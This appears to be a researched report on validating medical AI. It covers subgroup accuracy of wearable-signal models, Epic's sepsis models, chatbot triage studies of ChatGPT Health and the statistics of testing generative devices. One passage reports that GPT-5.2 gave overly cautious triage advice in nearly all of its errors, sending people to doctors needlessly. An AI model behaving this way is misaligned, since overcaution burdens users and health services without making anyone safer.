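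*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict Fitzpatrick skin type from the pulse signals of 823 people. The best method reached 55% accuracy. How good that is depends on how accurate it would be to always guess the most common type, but the researchers conclude that the signal clearly depends on skin tone. A model could therefore use skin tone as a cue even if nobody gives it that information.

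*Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) warns that adding medical records to wearable data may lead a model to learn how much care people receive instead of how ill they are.

### Group differences in wearable-signal models

Erturk and colleagues report results by race for five predictions. The figures below are for their behaviour and pulse models combined, with 95% intervals. The last column, calculated from their percentages, shows how little data some results are based on.

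| Prediction | AUROC, Black participants | AUROC, white participants | Positive examples among Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.82 (0.78–0.87) | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 105 people |
| Use of calcium-channel blockers, a blood pressure drug | 0.79 (0.75–0.84) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 101 people |
| Heart failure | 0.81 (0.68–0.92) | 0.87 (0.84–0.90) | 18 people |
| Respiratory infection | 0.63 (0.60–0.66) | 0.76 (0.76–0.77) | About 290 weeks |
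| Pregnancy | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) | 0.93 (0.92–0.93) | About 50 weeks |

The pregnancy gap is the largest but the least certain. The pulse model alone did no better than chance in Black participants (0.53), compared with 0.88 in white participants. But each pregnancy can supply about 43 positive weeks, so the 50 weeks could come from as few as two pregnancies. The published interval probably understates the uncertainty, as did the Duke study's interval, which was based on 308 readings from nine people.

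The infection result is stronger evidence of a real gap, because its 290 weeks come from roughly 50 or more infections. Participants reported these infections themselves, so differences in reporting could explain part of the gap. The smoking and blood pressure drug results show no gap. A model can therefore be equally accurate across racial groups for one prediction but not for another, even when both use the same signals.

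The data came from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which also supplied recordings for Apple's hypertension notification. The study underrepresents women, older adults and racial minorities. Dropout in the first year made the imbalance worse, according to *OpenMHC* (2026), a public benchmark for wearable models that reports each model's result for its worst-served group. Some developers can't check their data for such imbalances. *HiMAE* (2025), for example, describes a model trained on wearable data from four countries with no demographic information about the wearers.

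*Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) says that skin tone could plausibly bias blood pressure estimates from the pulse signal, but that nobody has yet demonstrated this. It also warns that a model trained mostly on one age range may work poorly in another.

### Whether fairness carries over

A model that is equally sensitive in two groups at one hospital may not be at another. Suppose that, like the device in the spectrum-effect example, it detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. At the first hospital, half the cases in each group are severe, so its sensitivity is 70% for each. At the second, group B tends to arrive later in the illness, and 80% of its cases are severe, compared with 20% in group A. The sensitivity there is 82% in group B and 58% in group A. Fitting a separate cut-off for each group at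 the first hospital wouldn't prevent this.

*FairTune* (2025) adapted heart-rate models that use pulse signals to new devices and settings. Gaps between demographic groups changed in one way when the models moved between consumer devices and in another when they moved between consumer and clinical devices. Giving underrepresented groups more weight during retraining reduced the gaps without making the models less accurate overall. Because the gaps depend on the setting, a developer who corrects them in one setting would have to check again in the next.

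The new Epic model's results by race have been more consistent. Its AUROC was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients in the Boston-area hospitals, and 0.92 and 0.88 at Mass General Brigham. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by race at their four sites beyond those expected from different rates of sepsis. However, Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, these figures won't show it, a problem similar to the undercounting of breathing events in sleep tests.

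Age made a larger difference. At the cut-off Tuttle and colleagues used, sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% in patients under 34, compared with 67% sensitivity and 68% specificity in those over 69. Apple's hypertension notification is also more likely to alert older people, whether or not they have the condition. The sepsis model's AUROC was lower in the oldest group (0.75, compared with 0.87 in the youngest), so a separate cut-off for older patients would not fully solve the problem.

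### Models that held up

Some models have kept most of their accuracy at new hospitals. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 15 patient groups and found an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Individual results ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at a hospital in the Yale system.

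The second sepsis model also did about as well in outside tests as in Epic's own, where its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can adapt to each site. Local retraining probably helps, but it can't fully explain the outside results, because the model reached 0.86 in the Boston-area hospitals without it.

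The difference is better explained by the outcomes Epic trained the models to predict than by the number of development sites, since both sepsis models were built on data from three health systems. Death and transfer to intensive care are recorded events, and Epic trained the second sepsis model on a clinical definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Outside researchers could apply the same definitions, so their tests measured what Epic had trained the models to do. Hospital practice still affects these outcomes, because transfers depend partly on local practice and Sepsis-3 depends partly on doctors' orders.

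Hospitals have been slow to replace the weaker first version. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it and 95 were using the second version, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

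## Chatbots that give health advice from watch data

Since January 2026, some general-purpose chatbots have been able to use Apple Watch data in their answers. Epic's sepsis models and the watch's notifications each look for one condition, but people can ask a chatbot anything, and no single reference test covers everything they ask. This makes chatbots much harder to validate, so researchers have tested narrower tasks, mainly triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark, cites a survey in which 41% of people who got health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

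### Products that read Apple Health data

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT for health questions, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* on 7 January 2026. It initially had a waiting list. A few days later, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which lets paying users import data from Apple Health (the iPhone app that stores the watch's readings) or its Android counterpart. Apple said it had not worked directly with either company on these products, according to *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a Washington Post column reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

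In July, OpenAI began offering the feature to all adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect Apple Health and their medical records, and ChatGPT can then use this information in any conversation, though by default it asks permission first. OpenAI moved the feature out of its separate area because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT.

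More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI, up from 230 million in January. Most of them may never have connected a watch, but the company's announcement gives no figure for this.

In January the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that AI should not make "medical or clinical claims" without the agency's review. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe what their products offer as information, and say that the products do not diagnose illness or replace doctors. Their chatbots can therefore comment on ten years of heart data without the kind of clinical study that Apple needed for a single notification.

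### One reporter's ten years of data

The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health access to records of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to score his heart health and longevity. It gave him an F, then raised the grade for his heart to a D after he connected his medical records. His doctor disagreed and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the chatbot's analysis "baseless".

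When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT gave grades ranging from F to B, and Claude gave grades from C to B−. ChatGPT also failed to retain his age, his sex and some recent vital signs from one conversation to the next.

No clinical measurement produces a letter grade for heart health, so no reference test can show whether a chatbot's grade is right. It is easier to check whether the chatbot gives the same grade each time it is given the same data. If it gives both an F and a B, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of the person's heart health.

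OpenAI said it could not reproduce such wide swings, and that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently in each conversation. Anthropic said chatbots' answers inherently vary. Fowler's column describes one man's data and an early version of the product, so it cannot show how often other people would get unstable grades. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts his account with the experience of a federal health official's family.

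Some of the trouble came from the watch's data. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise, which independent researchers have found to be 13% too low on average. Fowler's resting heart rate also shifted whenever he bought a new watch, probably because the devices measured it differently. ChatGPT treated these uncertain figures as clear signals about his health.

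### Reading a wearable record

Some questions about watch data have answers that researchers can check. In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of the language models behind chatbots on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real wearable users. Each record covered up to 500 days, and a program worked out the correct answers from the data. With ten options per question, guessing would score 10%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%. All three companies have since released stronger models.

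GPT-5.4 struggled mainly with calculations over long records. Its score rose to 71.3% when it could write and run code. Without code, it seems to have relied on general knowledge. On questions about how closely two signals moved together, it got 63% right when the link was predictable, as between steps and active calories, but only 15% when it had to find an equally strong link in the user's own data. A chatbot with this weakness may describe a typical person's data convincingly but be wrong about the user's.

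OpenAI says ChatGPT Health has custom code for organising health data, so it may do better than a model without it. But even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that its health advice is reliable. The benchmark treats the wearable's readings as correct, so a model could get full marks for reporting a jump in heart rate that came from a new sensor.

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks and found that the tasks matched real use poorly. Most involve analysing data that someone has already collected, and few involve earlier steps, such as deciding what to track. Few of the 5,000 examples in HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark, involve data that people recorded about themselves.

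OpenAI reports that all its GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult health tasks. Physicians also tested the feature with connected health data before the July launch. The announcement does not give error rates from that test, which would be the most relevant figures for someone deciding whether to connect a watch.

### Half of emergencies, or two diagnoses

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health two days after its announcement. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They tested each version with 16 variations of the patient's stated background, which produced 960 responses.

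For each scenario, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already set the correct level using clinical guidelines, but for half of the scenarios they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the other half, which had only one correct level, and four emergencies that the researchers added during peer review.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
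|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department: asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | 64 | 48% | 52% | |
| Go to the emergency department: four added emergencies | 128 | 100% | 0% | |

The 52% figure led to headlines such as Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The figure comes from only two diagnoses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health gave advice that was too mild in 28 of 32 responses about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. It made no such errors with the added emergencies, which were stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

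Sensitivity for emergencies was therefore 48% in the first set, 100% in the second and 83% in both combined. This is the spectrum effect again, since the added cases had unmistakable signs, while the first two were emergencies mainly because of how they were likely to develop. The right figure for the public depends on which emergencies people bring to the chatbot, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on that.

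The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 64 responses about asthma and ketoacidosis came from variations on four texts. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 36% to 61%. In the published review file, one peer reviewer objected that a model isn't really tested 960 times if the variations hardly affect its output. The Duke oximeter study had the same weakness.

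In non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health correctly told people to stay at home in 66% of responses when it had measurements and in 5% when it had only symptoms and history. Watch data might help in the same way, although the study's measurements included laboratory results that no watch can provide. Measurements did not improve responses to the two original emergencies (44% were correct with measurements and 53% without).

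An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations do not usually unfold that way. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, told their reviewers that real messages are less complete than the study's case descriptions, so real performance was unlikely to be better.

### How the answer format changes the score

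Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested both arguments on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They rewrote the basic version of each of the 60 original texts as a patient might write it, without adding or removing facts. They also compared answers that had to include one of four letters with answers in ordinary prose, which two language models then converted into letters.

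| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Patients' wording did not make the models consistently better or worse, so neither argument holds in general. The answer format mattered more, at least for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When answering in prose, a model might tell someone with signs of ketoacidosis to get medical care that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal or they could not do one. The conversion usually turned this into "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a missed emergency. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they always chose the emergency department.

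The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, three models each chose the emergency department in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when they answered in prose. Researchers therefore can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Doctors also disagree about the right answers. One physician reviewed 23 of the prose answers and rated 20 safe. For 15 disputed answers, the physician chose a level of urgency, and only six of those choices fell within the benchmark's accepted range. The physician did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If doctors settled on a lower urgency for that case, most of the errors behind the original 52% would disappear without any change in ChatGPT Health's advice.

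In about 60% of the prose answers, the model's advice on whether the patient needed urgent care depended on something it did not know, and in 37% it asked the patient a question. A doctor on the phone would do the same. *CARE-Bench* treats a request for more information as the correct response to some messages. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want researchers to prepare the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before its advice is scored.

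Their experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because each format produced a new answer. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health. But in the original data, ChatGPT Health got 80.0% of the same 60 basic cases right and one of the four emergencies wrong, which is close to the newer models' results with the original prompt.

### Changing only the patient

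Testing a chatbot on 16 versions of each case, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, is the nearest equivalent to testing an oximeter on different skin tones. The method is better in one respect, because researchers can give a chatbot the same case twice and change a single word, whereas two groups of patients never have exactly the same illnesses.

The study found no significant difference by race or gender. Among clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the advice was too mild in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of this dangerous error could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times as high for Black patients as for white patients. As with the watch's blood oxygen reading, a non-significant result from a small test doesn't establish equal performance.

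The prompts also stated a patient's race only if the patient was Black, so the test compared descriptions that mentioned race with otherwise identical ones that didn't. Real patients may differ in dialect, spelling, fluency or how an illness looks on their skin, and this design would miss any errors those differences cause.

A misleading remark about how serious the symptoms were had a clearer effect. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when such a remark was included. The remark had no significant effect on how often ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of clear cases, probably because borderline decisions are easier to change.

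The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-support message when a patient reported suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case had no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it had them. They then tried five more scenarios. In one, adding the results raised the number of responses with the message from 7 of 16 to all 16. In the other four, the message never appeared. A subgroup analysis by race, sex and age would not reveal the inconsistency, because it depends on what information the user includes.

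Tests could also vary the language of the prompts. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested 30 symptom descriptions in Japanese with 60 invented patients, who differed in health literacy, money worries and trust in medicine, among other things. The model continued to underestimate cases with warning signs. Because every prompt was in Japanese, the audit can't show whether language caused the errors. Testing that would require giving the model the same cases in at least two languages.

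### People and chatbots together

A chatbot may be able to give the right answer and still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios to act out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

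| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% of tests in which the model received the whole scenario. Often the user had left something out, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, users included one in their final answer at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation,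 only a third of which were correct, and users were not very good at telling which to keep.

Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, even some conditions for which fewer than 20% of users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

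The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which OpenAI says it has worked on. The participants were acting out an illness, so they could not notice symptoms that the scenario left out or feel how bad the pain was. The exact percentages may not apply to ChatGPT today, but a test of the model alone still can't measure how well people do with it. Up to the moment of the alert, the watch's notifications don't depend on the wearer describing anything.

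### The same question asked again

Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) measured consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt would get five in a row right 86% of the time, so a small error rate could produce a gap this large. The questions are not about medicine, and health advice may be more or less consistent.

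*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested triage advice from 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases that real people had described online, asking about each case ten times. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 20 of the 45 cases. GPT-4.5 was either always right or always wrong on each case, so if its first answer was wrong, someone who repeated the question to check it would get the same mistake again.

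Taking the most common of ten answers did not improve accuracy, so the errors were more systematic than random. Most were too cautious. Choosing the least urgent of the ten answers raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points because it offset some of this caution, but this rule would be dangerous in emergencies. If a chatbot recognises an emergency 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a user who asks three times and follows the least urgent answer would go to hospital only 73% of the time.

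Engineers can make a model's answers more repeatable by reducing the randomness in how it picks words. In the Japanese audit, this made the advice more consistent, but the model still underestimated cases with warning signs.

### The tested version and the one people use

Most of these researchers did not test the product the public uses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues and Kopka and colleagues both accessed the models through a developer interface. A consumer product may add instructions, safety filters, web search and the user's connected data, any of which could change the advice.

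This issue led to a public dispute over election answers. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) reported that a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had found errors in one in three of Claude's answers about how to vote. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Running the same questions through both the interface and the website, as the nonprofit did, is the right way to settle such a dispute, provided that outsiders can see both sets of answers.

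Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided this problem by using ChatGPT Health's own website, but their results soon became outdated. According to their log, the product was running a version of GPT-5 mini in January. By July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. Apple's change plan for the hypertension notification requires a new accuracy test before a retrained model reaches users. OpenAI reports benchmark gains for its new models, but its July announcement does not include a repeat of the January triage test.

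A newer model is not necessarily better at triage. In Kopka and colleagues' study, o1-mini was right in 74% of attempts, while the much newer GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right in only 52%. In all but one of GPT-5.2's 217 errors, its advice was too cautious, so it may miss few emergencies but would send many more people to a doctor unnecessarily.

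## Which parts of device validation carry over to learned models

The chatbot triage studies used the same basic method as an oximeter test. Researchers established the correct answers, collected the product's responses and compared groups of patients. But a laboratory can test an oximeter across its whole range of oxygen levels, while no list of questions covers everything people ask a chatbot. The products in the earlier sections also differ in who took part in their studies and whether people still use the tested version.

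| Product | What it measures or predicts | Reference test | Sample | Missing or scarce | Does it stay fixed? | Have outsiders retested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertip oximeters | Blood oxygen | Arterial blood | At least 10 healthy adults per model | Very dark skin, sick patients | Largely | Yes, dozens of models |
| Watch blood oxygen | Blood oxygen | Arterial blood | 50 in Apple's study | Sick patients, probably very dark skin | No, sensors and software change | Yes, older models |
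| Irregular rhythm notification | Atrial fibrillation | ECG patch, only after an alert | 419,297 enrolled, 450 usable patches | Reference tests for people without alerts, older people | No, Apple changed it | In small groups of patients |
| Sleep apnea notification | Moderate or severe apnea | Home sleep test | 1,278 | People over 65, wearers with too little data | Locked, with planned updates | None known |
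| Hypertension notification | Hypertension | A month of cuff readings | 1,863 | People with irregular rhythms, many volunteers with dark skin | Locked, with planned updates | None known |
| Epic's sepsis models | Sepsis | Definitions applied to hospital records | Tens of thousands of visits per study | Patients whose sepsis doctors overlooked | No, hospitals can retrain the second version | Yes, at many hospitals |
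| Skin-image classifiers | Skin disease | Biopsy | 656 images in one common test set | Often dark skin | Depends on the product | Yes |
| ChatGPT Health | Urgency of care | Levels set by three physicians | 30 scenarios, 960 responses | Real patients, languages other than English | No | Outsiders tested the January version |

A large sample did not guarantee complete evidence. In the Apple Heart Study, only about one participant in 930 supplied a usable reference test.

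Outsiders have mostly retested products that give quick results. Researchers can compare an oximeter with a blood sample in minutes, and a hospital can run a sepsis model on stored records. The hypertension notification gives one yes-or-no result a month without showing the underlying score, so a retest would take at least a month per volunteer. Apple could make retesting much faster by letting researchers run the locked model on stored sensor recordings.

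### People the study left out

Suppose a share *p* of the people with a condition belong to unrepresented groups, meaning they use the device but were absent from its study. Sensitivity is *s* in everyone else and *u* in the unrepresented groups. Then:

True sensitivity = (1 − *p*) × *s* + *p* × *u*

Nobody has measured *u*, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. True sensitivity therefore lies between (1 − *p*)*s* and (1 − *p*)*s* + *p*.

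Apple reported a sensitivity of 66.3% for the sleep apnea notification. If 20% of people with apnea belonged to unrepresented groups (*p* = 20%), the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 73%. Sampling error widens this range to 50% to 76%, based on the two ends of Apple's confidence interval. Recruiting more people from the represented groups would bring the range back towards 53% to 73%, but could never make it narrower than *p*, or 20 percentage points. People in an unrepresented group learn even less from the study, because sensitivity in their own group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

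The limits are extreme cases. The watch would reach the lower one only if it missed every case in the unrepresented groups. The same formula works for specificity, which could be much lower than measured but only slightly higher. If 20% of people without apnea were unrepresented, Apple's specificity of 98.5% could be anything from 79% to 99%. At a prevalence of 10%, the share of correct alerts would be 83% with Apple's figure and 26% at the lower limit.

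Knowing the physical mechanism can narrow the range without new volunteers. The sleep apnea notification relies on movement, so skin colour can't affect its sensor as it affects an optical one. If engineers could use this kind of reasoning to show that *u* was within 20 points of *s*, true sensitivity would lie between about 62% and 70%. But it is easy to get a mechanism wrong. Skin tone affects oximeters even though in theory it shouldn't. The argument is weaker still for a neural network, because engineers seldom know which features of the signal determine the output.

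New data are more reliable. Suppose researchers tested 100 people with apnea from the unrepresented groups and the watch flagged 50 of them. The 95% interval for *u* would run from about 40% to 60%. Leaving aside sampling error in the original study, the range for overall sensitivity would shrink from 20 points to 4 (61% to 65%). Testing these 100 people would narrow the range more than testing any number of additional people from the groups Apple already tested.

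A manufacturer can also exclude a group from the intended use, as Apple excludes pregnant wearers from the hypertension notification. On paper this reduces *p* to zero. The exclusion protects people only if they know about it or the product enforces it, and it leaves them without the feature.

### The cost of testing every group

To estimate sensitivity within a margin of *m* either side, with 95% confidence, a study needs about this many people with the condition:

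*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *m*²

Estimating a sensitivity near 50% to within 5 percentage points requires about 385 people with the condition, while estimating it to within 10 points requires 97. If 10% of volunteers have the condition, a study needs to recruit 3,850 people to find 385 cases. Apple analysed 389 people with moderate or severe apnea and 585 with hypertension, so each study had enough cases to achieve the 5-point margin for one group.

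Comparing groups is harder. If two groups have 385 cases each, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 7 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Testing each combination of traits separately multiplies the sample size a study needs. Two sexes, three age bands, three skin-tone groups and two ranges of body size make 36 combinations. At 385 cases each, a study would need 13,860 cases, or nearly 139,000 volunteers at a prevalence of 10%. One more trait with two values would double both numbers.

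Researchers can save money by recruiting people already known to have the condition, but the spectrum effect then tends to inflate sensitivity. They can also estimate the effect of each trait separately and add the effects up, at the risk of missing a problem that affects only one combination of traits. Suppose sensitivity is 20% in dark-skinned women and 60% in dark-skinned men and in light-skinned people of either sex, and the four groups are the same size. A model that adds separate effects for sex and skin tone would estimate 30% for dark-skinned women and 50% for dark-skinned men. This would understate the problem for dark-skinned women and wrongly suggest that there is one for dark-skinned men.

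With a chatbot, researchers can change the patient's description and send another query, so testing all 36 combinations is practical. However, such a test misses differences in how real patients describe their symptoms.

### Methods that carry over unchanged

Researchers can apply several safeguards from device studies to learned models without understanding the models' internal workings, just as they can test an oximeter without opening it.

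Fixing the endpoint and cut-off in advance is even more important for a learned model, because developers can quickly and easily try many versions on the same stored data. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, all with a true sensitivity of 66%, and tests each on 389 cases. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 71% on average by luck. The developer should therefore choose a version using one set of data and test it on another.

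Public benchmarks make it harder to keep training and test data separate, because a language model's training data may already contain the test questions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on oximeters addresses a similar problem by keeping calibration volunteers out of the accuracy test.

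Blinding needs no changes either. In the discussion paper, the FDA calls for graders independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. It would apply this rule even if the grader were a language model.

An independent retest found that Epic's first sepsis model worked poorly at the University of Michigan. The researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records, and outsiders could test any model the same way if its owner gives them access.

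Publishing the number of cases and alerts in each group is the easiest of these safeguards, since the developer already has the data. Detailed results by group are still uncommon. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) reviewed studies of FDA-cleared AI devices. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous samples and limited subgroup analysis.

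### Methods that need changes

A chatbot's answer or a generated radiology report has no reference measurement equivalent to an arterial blood sample. The FDA suggests comparing such output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with what a median clinician would do. The second option changes the claim from "correct" to "as good as a typical doctor". If the median doctor makes a serious error in 10% of cases, a system that errs in 9% would pass. That may be a sensible standard, provided that anyone who describes the result as 91% safe also mentions the comparison.

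Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers want language models to do some of the grading. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA contract to develop a "jury" of models that would evaluate generated reports from a million radiology exams. The jury is itself a test, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 5% of reports contain a serious error, and the jury catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound reports. It would flag 9.25% of all reports, nearly twice the true error rate. Using a million reports would reduce sampling error to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it would not correct this overestimate.

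Researchers can correct it if they know how accurate the jury is:

True error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5%. But people have to grade some reports to measure the jury's accuracy. Innolitics suggests that people could grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and leave the rest to a model. Only about 50 of those 1,000 would contain a serious error, so the interval for a jury sensitivity of 90% would run from about 79% to 96%. The jury might also miss errors for the same reasons the model makes them, much as a watch and a fingertip oximeter may agree because both use light.

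Researchers also need to define groups differently for learned models. Skin tone was the obvious grouping for an oximeter, but a learned model's errors may depend on factors missing from demographic tables, such as the type of camera or whether a doctor already suspects sepsis. For generative systems, the FDA's proposed tests would also cover dialect, accent and literacy. Researchers will find some vulnerable groups only by searching through errors. A long enough search always turns up some group with bad results, so they should confirm each finding on new data.

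Manufacturers have a harder time guaranteeing a locked version when their product depends on another company's model, which may be updated without notice. The FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect such updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night. This would reveal a large change quickly, but if the alarm went off at any result that chance produces 5% of the time, there would be about 18 false alarms a year. The test would also detect only changes in the software. If a hospital began to admit sicker patients, the nightly score would stay the same while accuracy on the wards fell.

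### Open-ended systems

A conventional device study tests a representative sample of the inputs a product will receive. The FDA says the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

If a test of *n* randomly chosen conversations finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 conversations, that is 0.3%. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so even at one conversation each, that rate would mean about 900,000 serious errors a week. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take 300,000 graded conversations with no serious errors. Researchers would also have to draw those conversations from real use, and the published triage tests did not use such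 a sample.

A single sensitivity figure makes little sense for a conversational AI system. Sensitivity requires a defined condition and a defined group of people who have it, but a conversation can start with a question about sleep and end with advice about chest pain. The outcome also depends partly on what the user thinks to mention.

The strongest reply is that society already licenses doctors, who make many kinds of decisions, without testing them on every possible patient. The FDA's paper builds on this comparison. A device would first take standardised tests in up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses, staying within its intended role and answering consistently when a question is reworded. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options include stored patient records, a silent trial alongside normal care, actors playing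 patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In examples Innolitics gives from the paper, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure, so developers could not earn a good safety score through excessive caution.

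The comparison with doctors is imperfect because language models are less predictable than people across related cases. A person who manages a difficult case can usually manage related, easier ones, so an examiner can infer a good deal from a few questions. In the January test, ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke but gave advice that was too mild in most of the asthma cases. In the Oxford study, the models' good exam results did not predict how well people did when they used them. A medical licence also requires years of supervised practice, which a test battery doesn't replace.

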